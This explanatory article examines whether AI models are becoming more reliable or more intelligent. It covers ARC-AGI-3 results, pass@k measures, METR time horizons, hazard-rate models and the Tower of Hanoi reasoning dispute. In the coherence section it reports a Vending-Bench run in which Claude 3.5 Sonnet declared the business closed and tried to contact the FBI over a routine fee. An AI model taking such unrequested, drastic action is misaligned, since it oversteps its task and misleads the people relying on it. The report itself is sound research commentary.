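# Are AI models becoming more reliable or more intelligent? How the two are told apart

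## What it means for a model to be more reliable, to learn from less data, or to be smarter

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies release new ones every few months, and a new model usually scores higher than the last on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A higher score can have several causes. The new model may solve problems that no earlier model could, or it may solve every time the problems that the old model solved only half the time. It may have learned more from the same training data, or been trained on more data. Sometimes the model has hardly changed but was tested under better conditions. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened, and researchers, forecasters and the companies disagree about how much each has contributed to recent progress.

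For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by playing. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and sends its moves back. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew long.

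OpenAI had already seen this effect in July with the older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the testers kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old history instead of deleting it. The model was the same in both runs. The gap between 7.8% and 99.9% therefore reflects at least two things, better handling of memory and some change in the model. The change in the model is harder to describe. Astra may be better at working out unfamiliar rules or at keeping track of a long game, and its training may have included more practice of a similar kind.

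### Where a model's abilities come from

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they have it predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and adjust its internal settings after each batch. Leading models train on tens of trillions of these pieces, according to the programmer and blogger Steve Newman (*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025)). Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage.

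In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and an automatic checker grades each attempt, using a known answer in mathematics or a set of tests for a computer program. Training then makes outputs like those that passed more likely. As Newman points out, this yields roughly one bit of learning per attempt, a pass or a fail, however long the attempt took. Developers also use reinforcement learning to get models to write out a long chain of thought, the reasoning before an answer. Models that do so generally perform better when they can reason for longer.

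### Reliability, consistency, robustness and coherence

Reliability is how dependably a model does what it is able to do. Engineers who certify aircraft, reactors and cars treat it as separate from performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, applies that approach to AI agents, which are models that take actions through software tools. The paper divides reliability into four parts. Consistency is getting the same result when the same task runs again under the same conditions. Robustness is keeping up performance when wording, tools or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. For example, an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan". Predictability is whether a model's stated confidence matches its success rate, and safety is how little damage its failures do. Predictability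 and safety matter a great deal to anyone using an agent, but they bear less on whether it has become smarter or merely steadier.

A model's outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where each task is run several times and *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The value for a task is 1 when all the runs agree and 0 when they split evenly, so a model that fails a task on every run gets a perfect consistency score for it. This is deliberate, since the aim is to measure steadiness separately from skill, but it makes the score of little use to a buyer who does not also have the success rate. Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1.

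Coherence is keeping to one goal and plan through a long task, including noticing and repairing mistakes. A model can be good at every step and still fail at the whole task because it lacks coherence. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this by having models run a simulated vending-machine business. Each job, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is easy, but doing them all consistently over a long period is difficult. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to restock, announced that the business was closed, and then tried to contact the FBI when its account was still charged the daily fee. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has speculated that long-term coherence is the main thing that models good at short tasks still need to become AI co-workers.

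A similar-sounding term means something else. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error a model repeats on every run, and variance is the error that varies from run to run. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A value of 0 means the model always goes wrong in the same way, and a value of 1 means all of its error is variance. Error-incoherence compares separate runs of the same task, whereas coherence in the vending-machine sense is about behavior within a single run.

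### Two models with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Model A always solves 50 of them and never solves the other 50. Model B has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. If each model gets one attempt per task, both average 50%. This measure, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is called pass@1, and most published scores use it.

Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^5 is the chance that all five do. Model B fails all five with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so its pass@5 is about 97%. Its chance of succeeding on all five is also 1 in 32, so its pass^5 is about 3%. For model A both figures stay at 50%, because repeating an attempt never changes the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of elementary questions, treats measures like pass@5 as a model's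 capability ceiling and measures like pass^5 as its reliability floor.

Suppose next that both models improve to 75%. Model A learns to solve 25 tasks it had never solved, while Model B goes from solving each of the same 100 tasks two times in four to solving it three times in four.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
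| Model A, after | 75% | 75% | 75% | 1 |
| Model B, before | 50% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| Model B, after | 75% | 99.9% | 24% | 0.25 |

Both models have the same headline score, but model A gained ability while model B became more reliable. Training could also make model B solve 75 tasks every time and the other 25 never. Its pass^5 would rise from 3% to 75% and its pass@5 would fall from 97% to 75%, so it would be far more reliable but would solve fewer tasks at least once in five attempts.

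The arithmetic for model B holds only if the attempts are independent, like coin tosses. Pass@5 can also be high through guessing alone. On questions with four options, blind guessing gets at least one of five attempts right about 76% of the time, so a high pass@5 is evidence of ability only on questions where guessing is very unlikely to succeed.

An increase in error-incoherence doesn't prove that a model has become less reliable. If each run counts as a pass or a fail, a model with success rate *p* on every task has variance *p*(1 − *p*) and total error 1 − *p*, so its error-incoherence is *p*. Model B therefore makes fewer errors as it improves, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75% because variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues also note that a model can have less error overall and higher error-incoherence.

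### The time horizon

Much of the argument about AI progress concerns a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted this curve to the results of each model:

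chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. The hours measure how hard a task is for people, and a model that succeeds usually finishes much faster.

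A model's horizon may lengthen because it has gained new abilities or because it works more reliably, and the curve doesn't show which. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a real model that resembles both model A and model B. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It resembled model A on the first two groups and model B on the last.

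The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is a risky measure of reliability, according to a note by METR (2026) on the limits of the method. The curve has only two adjustable numbers per model, so better results on very hard tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on easier tasks.

Kwa and colleagues credit the longer horizons to greater reliability and to better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Among the failed runs they reviewed, an early GPT-4 model repeated an action that was not working in 12 of 31, and the later o1 did so in 2 of 32, which looks like a gain in coherence. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures came on harder tasks because it had succeeded at the easier ones, so the counts are better evidence of the kinds of failure than of their rates.

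### Learning from less data, and learning to do more things

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Newman compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had logged millions of hours by August 2025 and were still working up to driving on motorways and in snow. He suspects that the term covers several different abilities, since learning a new job and spotting the trick in a mathematical problem may have little in common.

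Learning during training is also different from learning during a task. Astra is impressive at learning during a task. ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the games' levels. In 2025 Newman doubted that models could pick up new ideas from a few examples in front of them, citing their poor results on earlier ARC-AGI puzzles, but that evidence no longer holds. However, the number of moves Astra needs in a new game doesn't measure how much data and practice went into training it, and that amount may have been vast.

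General capability is the ability to do many different kinds of tasks, including tasks the model was not trained for. A model can improve greatly in one field without it. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but still scored 7.8% on those puzzle games. OpenAI's experiment showed that the harness was partly responsible for the low score, but even with the model's memory restored, it reached only 38.3% on the public set.

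### What should count as intelligence

People who agree on all of these measurements can still disagree about whether a model has become smarter, because they define the word differently. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it has had. He doesn't count skill itself as intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough practice data. In his example, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could play any video game well with unlimited practice data, but it would be no better at anything else. OpenAI's Dota 2 program had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play when it beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions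 had found ways to beat it reliably.

Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a model that learns as much from less data is smarter, while a model that scores higher after training on more data may only be more skilled. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that, in practice, the benchmarks built on the definition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Definitions based on performance can instead be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

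People also disagree about whether persistence and error correction are part of intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. ARC Prize counts correcting course as new information arrives as part of "agentic intelligence", so by its definition a model that gets better at repairing its mistakes has become more intelligent. Someone else could count the same improvement as greater coherence and conclude that the model thinks no better than before.

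The software engineer Sean Goedecke takes the narrower view of intelligence in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, a response to a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that many traits besides intelligence determine what a model can do. In late 2025, models from OpenAI and Anthropic became able to complete complex tasks from start to finish. The reason may have been intelligence, but it may also have been a larger working memory, rote familiarity with the usual tools, better use of the text already in front of the model, or a manner of working that suited the software around it. Goedecke concedes that all of these are "plausibly 'intelligence'", but he distinguishes them because a developer might produce them with clever tricks, or even by rewording the model's standing instructions, without much more computing power.

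Goedecke's example is a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Goedecke says that in every failure the model noted that the solution would take many hundreds of steps and declined to write them out, though it could easily have written a program to do so. He concludes that the models lacked persistence, not intelligence. The example shows that a low score doesn't always mean a model can't find the method. It doesn't show that the models would have carried out every step correctly had they tried, which is a separate ability. OpenAI's experiment with Sol supports his general claim more firmly, because a change in memory alone tripled the score.

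Peter Kirgis, one of the Princeton group, writes in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) that AI can change the world without becoming any smarter and that "we just need it to be less 'stupid.'" He means that models should know what they do not know, compensate for their limitations and keep going in open-ended settings without getting stuck. He lists signs that this is happening. The best models had reached about human level on a test of common-sense questions, and the four newest models in his simulated customer-service test never broke policy when a user tried to talk them into it. He also quotes an example in which Claude managed the difficult task of setting up a game of noughts and crosses through a whiteboard program's interface, but then lost the game.

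In his group's results, accuracy had risen a good deal while overall consistency had stayed nearly flat. Outcomes had slowly become steadier, but the route and cost of each run still varied almost as much as before. So his view is not quite that models have become more reliable. Some of what he calls being less stupid, such as learning to operate a computer, could just as well count as new ability.

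Others hold that the gains are broad and general, and that steadier execution is not enough to explain them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports leading results in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, along with a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI attributes the model to combined advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also argues that the gains are broad. Their case is strong, because greater care alone should help a model with tasks it could already do some of the time, but would not easily explain how Astra mastered unfamiliar games on which GPT-5.5, a model from earlier the same year, had scored 0.4%. OpenAI has an interest in this reading, but ARC Prize, which set the games test, also calls Astra a step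 change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", though it declines to call it human-level general intelligence.

Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts that the advance looks genuine. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust the new ability is, and he expects it to be at its best where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy, and cautions that it may not be general. This finding is about where progress has sped up, so models could still be improving in every field, but faster in those two.

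### Why forecasters care

If recent models are mostly like model B, they can already do many tasks on a good run. Further training could then make them reliable at those tasks, but there would be less reason to expect them to succeed at kinds of work they have always failed at. If they have instead been gaining general capability, they should become able to do new kinds of task without special training for each. If the gains have come mainly from more data and practice, progress should continue fastest where practice is easy to provide and a program can check the results, and should be slower in work that is rare, private or a matter of judgement.

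The difference is clearest where mistakes have serious consequences. Kirgis regards a 50% success rate on six-hour tasks as essentially useless, because the chance of completing three in a row is only one in eight. According to METR, some tasks that depend on reliability and are hard to check are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Current tests provide little information about success rates that high. METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty, to measure a 99% time horizon.

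Forecasts for the next few years also depend on what long tasks require. One argument is that the skills needed level off, so a model that can run a one-month project is nearly ready for a two-month project, and horizons should start to double faster. Newman doubts this because a longer project may call for work that makes no sense in a shorter one, such as spending two weeks trying out rival designs. There is little data to decide between these views. METR notes that in the AI Futures timelines model, changing the one number that sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

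## How a small fall in the error rate lengthens the tasks a model can finish

A long task is a chain of smaller steps, so a small change in how often a model gets each step right can greatly change how often it reaches the end. The simplest way to model this is to assume that every step must succeed, that each succeeds with the same probability *q*, and that the steps do not affect one another. The chance of completing *n* steps is then:

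chance of success = *q*ⁿ

Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*q*)

When errors are rare, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of completing 693 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
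| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 93% |

A model's success rate on single steps can rise from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, without the model learning any new kind of step. But on a task of 693 steps, that gain raises its success rate from about one in a thousand attempts to one in two. Someone who had tried the old model on that task a hundred times would probably never have seen it succeed, and could reasonably conclude that the new model had gained an ability, even if it had only become more reliable on single steps.

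METR's original results roughly fit this pattern. Kwa and colleagues included 66 single-step tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, which take a person less than a minute. An early version of GPT-4 scored 98% on them and o1 scored 100%. On the main set of longer software tasks, the same two models scored 23% and 54%. But GPT-4 Turbo also scored 100% on the single-step tasks and only 23% on the longer ones. The scores are rounded to the nearest percent, so 100% could mean a success rate of 99.5% or 99.99%, and a model with the higher rate would be able to finish tasks fifty times as long. The longer tasks may also need skills that the single-step tasks don't test.

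### A constant risk of failure

Real tasks do not come divided into equal steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, therefore measured length in minutes of skilled-human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed his method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which here means the chance of a fatal mistake in the next stretch of a task, given that none has happened yet. Ord proposed that each AI agent has a constant hazard rate. If *T* is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

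S(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

The horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Only the total length of a task matters, so an hour's task can be treated as one piece or as six pieces of ten minutes.

Under this model, one horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon, which explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at the same pace. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon at two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, so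 the hazard rate would have fallen by a factor of about 3,300 between them.

METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.322, given the noise in the data. He also fitted his curve to the results of six agents and judged that it matched them about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. He did not run a formal statistical comparison but said someone should. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) later tried both kinds of curve on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Both gave much the same ranking of models and similar horizons.

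Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to follow a different curve. The professionals METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would therefore predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks.

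### A risk that falls as the task goes on

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ)

The scale, λ, is the task length at which the chance of success is about 37%. Doubling λ doubles the horizon at every success rate. The shape, κ, controls how the hazard rate changes during a task. If κ is 1, the hazard rate stays constant, which gives Ord's original model. If κ is above 1, it rises. If κ is below 1, it falls, so a run that has gone an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in its first minute.

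Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. Suppose that a person and a model both succeed half the time on two-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, both would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks. The model would instead succeed on 35% with a κ of 0.6, and the person on 41% with a κ of 0.37. On tasks shorter than two hours, the person's lower κ means they would fail more often than the model.

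Hamilton read the lower human figure as a sign of better error correction. The idea is that someone who notices and repairs mistakes, and who understands a task better as it goes on, becomes less likely to fail. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant hazard rate was probably wrong. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He also noted that κ stayed near 0.6 as models improved, while almost all the progress came through λ. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout the task, but it fell during the task in much the same way as before.

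A model can become much better at repairing errors without any change in κ, so a nearly constant κ doesn't show that models have hardly improved at repair. Suppose that a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and then learns to catch and fix 90% of its mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps now end in a lasting error, so the task length it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. The hazard rate is ten times lower but still constant, so the improvement appears in λ, just as it would if the model had made fewer mistakes. Repair would lower κ only if it became more effective later in the task. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that asking models to reconsider can also spoil correct answers, so tests should count the answers spoiled as well as the mistakes fixed.

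The human figure is also doubtful. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour human horizon artificially low, since they paid people to work for up to eight hours. Their payment scheme rewarded quick guesses and giving up early, and some people lacked the expertise for the task. Such failures can happen on short tasks as well as long ones, so they could flatten the human curve and lower its κ for reasons unrelated to how well people repair mistakes.

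### Testing the curves on GPT-5

METR published time horizons for GPT-5 of two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 0.18, well below the 0.322 in Ord's original model, which would have predicted an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. Under a Weibull curve, the ratio is 0.322 raised to the power 1/κ, so a ratio of 0.18 requires a κ of about 0.67, which is within the range Hamilton found for leading models.

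The table shows what three curves imply. All three match GPT-5's 50% horizon, and the last two also match its 80% horizon. METR uses the log-logistic curve.

| Curve | 80% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 9% | 2 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.67 | 25 minutes | 20% | 14 seconds |
| Log-logistic | 25 minutes | 26% | 29 seconds |

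GPT-5's results therefore seem to fit Hamilton's model better than Ord's, but this is weak evidence. A comment in *tdko s shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives 95% confidence intervals of 1 to 4.5 hours for the longer horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the shorter one. Ord's 44 minutes is well inside the second interval. Also, METR reads both horizons from one fitted curve, so their ratio only measures how steep that curve is.

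The steepness depends on how the analyst fits the curve. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites METR's figures from that month for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were about 55 and 20 minutes. The correction raised the ratio from 0.25 to 0.36, which would imply that the hazard rate rises slightly during a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted a slope for GPT-5 to METR's original set of tasks. That slope implies a ratio of about 0.29, much closer to Ord's prediction.

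The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better overall than the Weibull, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon in these fits was only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. But he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, though much useful work requires that success rate.

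### What METR saw in failed runs

Records of what models did in each run provide a different kind of evidence. Kwa and colleagues attributed the longer horizons to a mix of steadiness and ability. In their full count of randomly sampled failures by the early GPT-4 model and o1, they assigned each run one main cause.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan or wrong choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
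| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating an action that was not working | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The clearest change is that models now repeat actions less often. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash into a program, tried many times to fix it, and gave up. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place and made several faulty repairs, but then rewrote the whole file and solved the problem.

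Other improvements look more like knowledge or understanding. GPT-3 often could not write a command in the required format even after a reminder, while o1-preview edited files without difficulty. When asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o looked only at buildings completed that year, while o1-preview correctly included older ones. A model that misreads the question will probably fail even if it carries out the remaining steps carefully.

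Some failures are hard to classify as a lack of intelligence or a lack of reliability. In one task, the agents had to open a file whose text encoding they did not know. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that would have identified the right one. They may not have known that the command applied, or they may have known and failed to use it.

The tasks also differ from the simple *q*ⁿ model. Kwa and colleagues say that very few of them can be failed through a single mistake, other than submitting an answer too early. Agents can usually try again after an error, so the hazard rate on these tasks mostly reflects unrepaired mistakes. For o1, half of the sampled failures involved abandoning the task or submitting too early. Another year of progress could have come largely from models checking their work before submitting it, and the horizon would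 have risen just as it would from better reasoning.

### Why the curves cannot identify the cause

Two models can both get 99% of steps right on average but fail for different reasons. One can do every kind of step but makes a random mistake 1% of the time. The other makes no random mistakes but always fails the 1% of steps it doesn't know how to do. If those steps are scattered at random among tasks, both models complete about half of all 69-step tasks, and their success rates fall along the same curve as tasks get longer.

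Now suppose that both models improve until they get 99.9% of steps right. The first has become more careful, while the second has learned to do nine-tenths of the steps it could not do before. Both horizons grow tenfold, so the curve is the same whether a model has become more reliable or more able. GPT-5 seems to have had both kinds of weakness, since it always failed some tasks near its horizon and succeeded only sometimes on others.

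The fall in the hazard rate has a similar problem, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy for a model, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. At a length of one hour, the model succeeds on 92% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, an average of 58%. At four hours, it succeeds on 71% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, an average of 36%. A constant hazard rate that gave 58% at one hour would give only 12% at four. The combined curve flattens because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, so the hazard rate appears to fall as each task goes on.

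Zhao proves that this can account for the whole effect. A mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate could produce any Weibull curve with κ below 1. Even tasks with rising hazard rates could produce the same curve if they differ enough in difficulty. In one simulation with a constant hazard rate inside every task, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than for most AI models. So a κ of 0.6 does not show that models repair their mistakes, or that anything improves during a task. This is a strong objection to the error-repair reading because it would apply even if METR had unlimited data of the same kind.

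Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the people METR recorded spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) find in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that human time predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole. But they warn that jumps in the horizon between about 2 and 30 minutes should be interpreted differently from jumps elsewhere. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range.

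Running each task several times provides some of the missing information by showing how much the tasks differ from one another. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate how the hazard rate changes within a task and found no clear evidence that it falls. For the five strongest models on METR's original tasks, the estimates pointed to a rising rate. On the newer set of tasks, the evidence for a rise disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps would be in a short task.

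Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. The drop was even larger for gpt-oss-20b on longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens (pieces of text) for Qwen.

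The success rate per step therefore depends partly on the length of the task. A model could finish longer tasks because it handles long inputs better, even if its arithmetic on short ones hasn't improved. Benchmark designers could detect this by giving models short and long tasks that begin identically and recording whether each run is still correct at the same point.

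## Tests that isolate long execution from single-step thinking

To complete a long task, a model has to work out what to do and then carry out many steps without losing track of its progress. Researchers have tried to measure these two abilities separately by removing the need for one of them. Some give the model a complete plan, so any failure must come from carrying it out. Others forbid written reasoning, so the model can use only what it works out in a single step.

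### Adding numbers for many turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task that needs no insight. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the tester names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge because the dictionary stays in view, and it doesn't have to plan because the tester supplies each word.

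The first experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, ranging from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The models had to state each total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still having a perfect record by the fifteenth turn. A model that kept getting 99% of turns right would still have had about a 50% chance of a perfect record after 69 turns.

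Larger models carried out the task correctly for much longer than smaller ones. The task doesn't require the greater knowledge or better planning that people usually expect from a larger model, so the gain looks like mainly a gain in reliability. One possible explanation is that a large model contains several internal routes to the same answer, which correct one another. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this by combining several answers from one model, but that did not reproduce the benefit of size.

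They also found that accuracy on each turn fell as a run went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the model's earlier mistakes in it. To separate these causes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100.

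Even when the invented history contained no mistakes, the models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone made them less accurate. This effect was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in those with more than 200 billion parameters. But the models also made more new mistakes when the history contained more of them, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, and larger size did not prevent it. Their explanation is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

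Self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake, so it cannot end a perfect run. It matters in work where a mistake doesn't ruin the task and the agent continues with the mistake still in its context. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in benchmarks of this kind, where agents do household tasks, shop online or look up answers to questions.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them toward correct answers rather than likely continuations. Their software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Some of the gain in reliability can therefore come from controlling what is in the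 model's context.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, could add over 100. The table gives the longest sums that four leading models of 2025 got right at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the per-step error rate that would produce this result if every step were equally likely to go wrong.

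| Model | Numbers added in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

GPT-5 handled sums 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step would be enough to explain the gap. But a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, so the result may reflect a good method as well as accurate steps. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real agents must choose among many actions, and the test gives no credit for undoing a mistake, which real agents can often do.

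### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple paper that Goedecke read as evidence that models lack persistence, started a longer argument about whether the models had failed to reason or only failed to write everything down. It tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing their rules. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, which take at least 255 moves.

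As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although most of their allowance was unused. They failed at about the same size even when they were given the algorithm and only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Another puzzle requires pairs of people to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, it has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had scored zero on impossible problems. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under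 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials. The result shows that the models knew the method, but they may have memorised it, since the puzzle is famous. Writing a program also doesn't test whether they can carry out the moves themselves.

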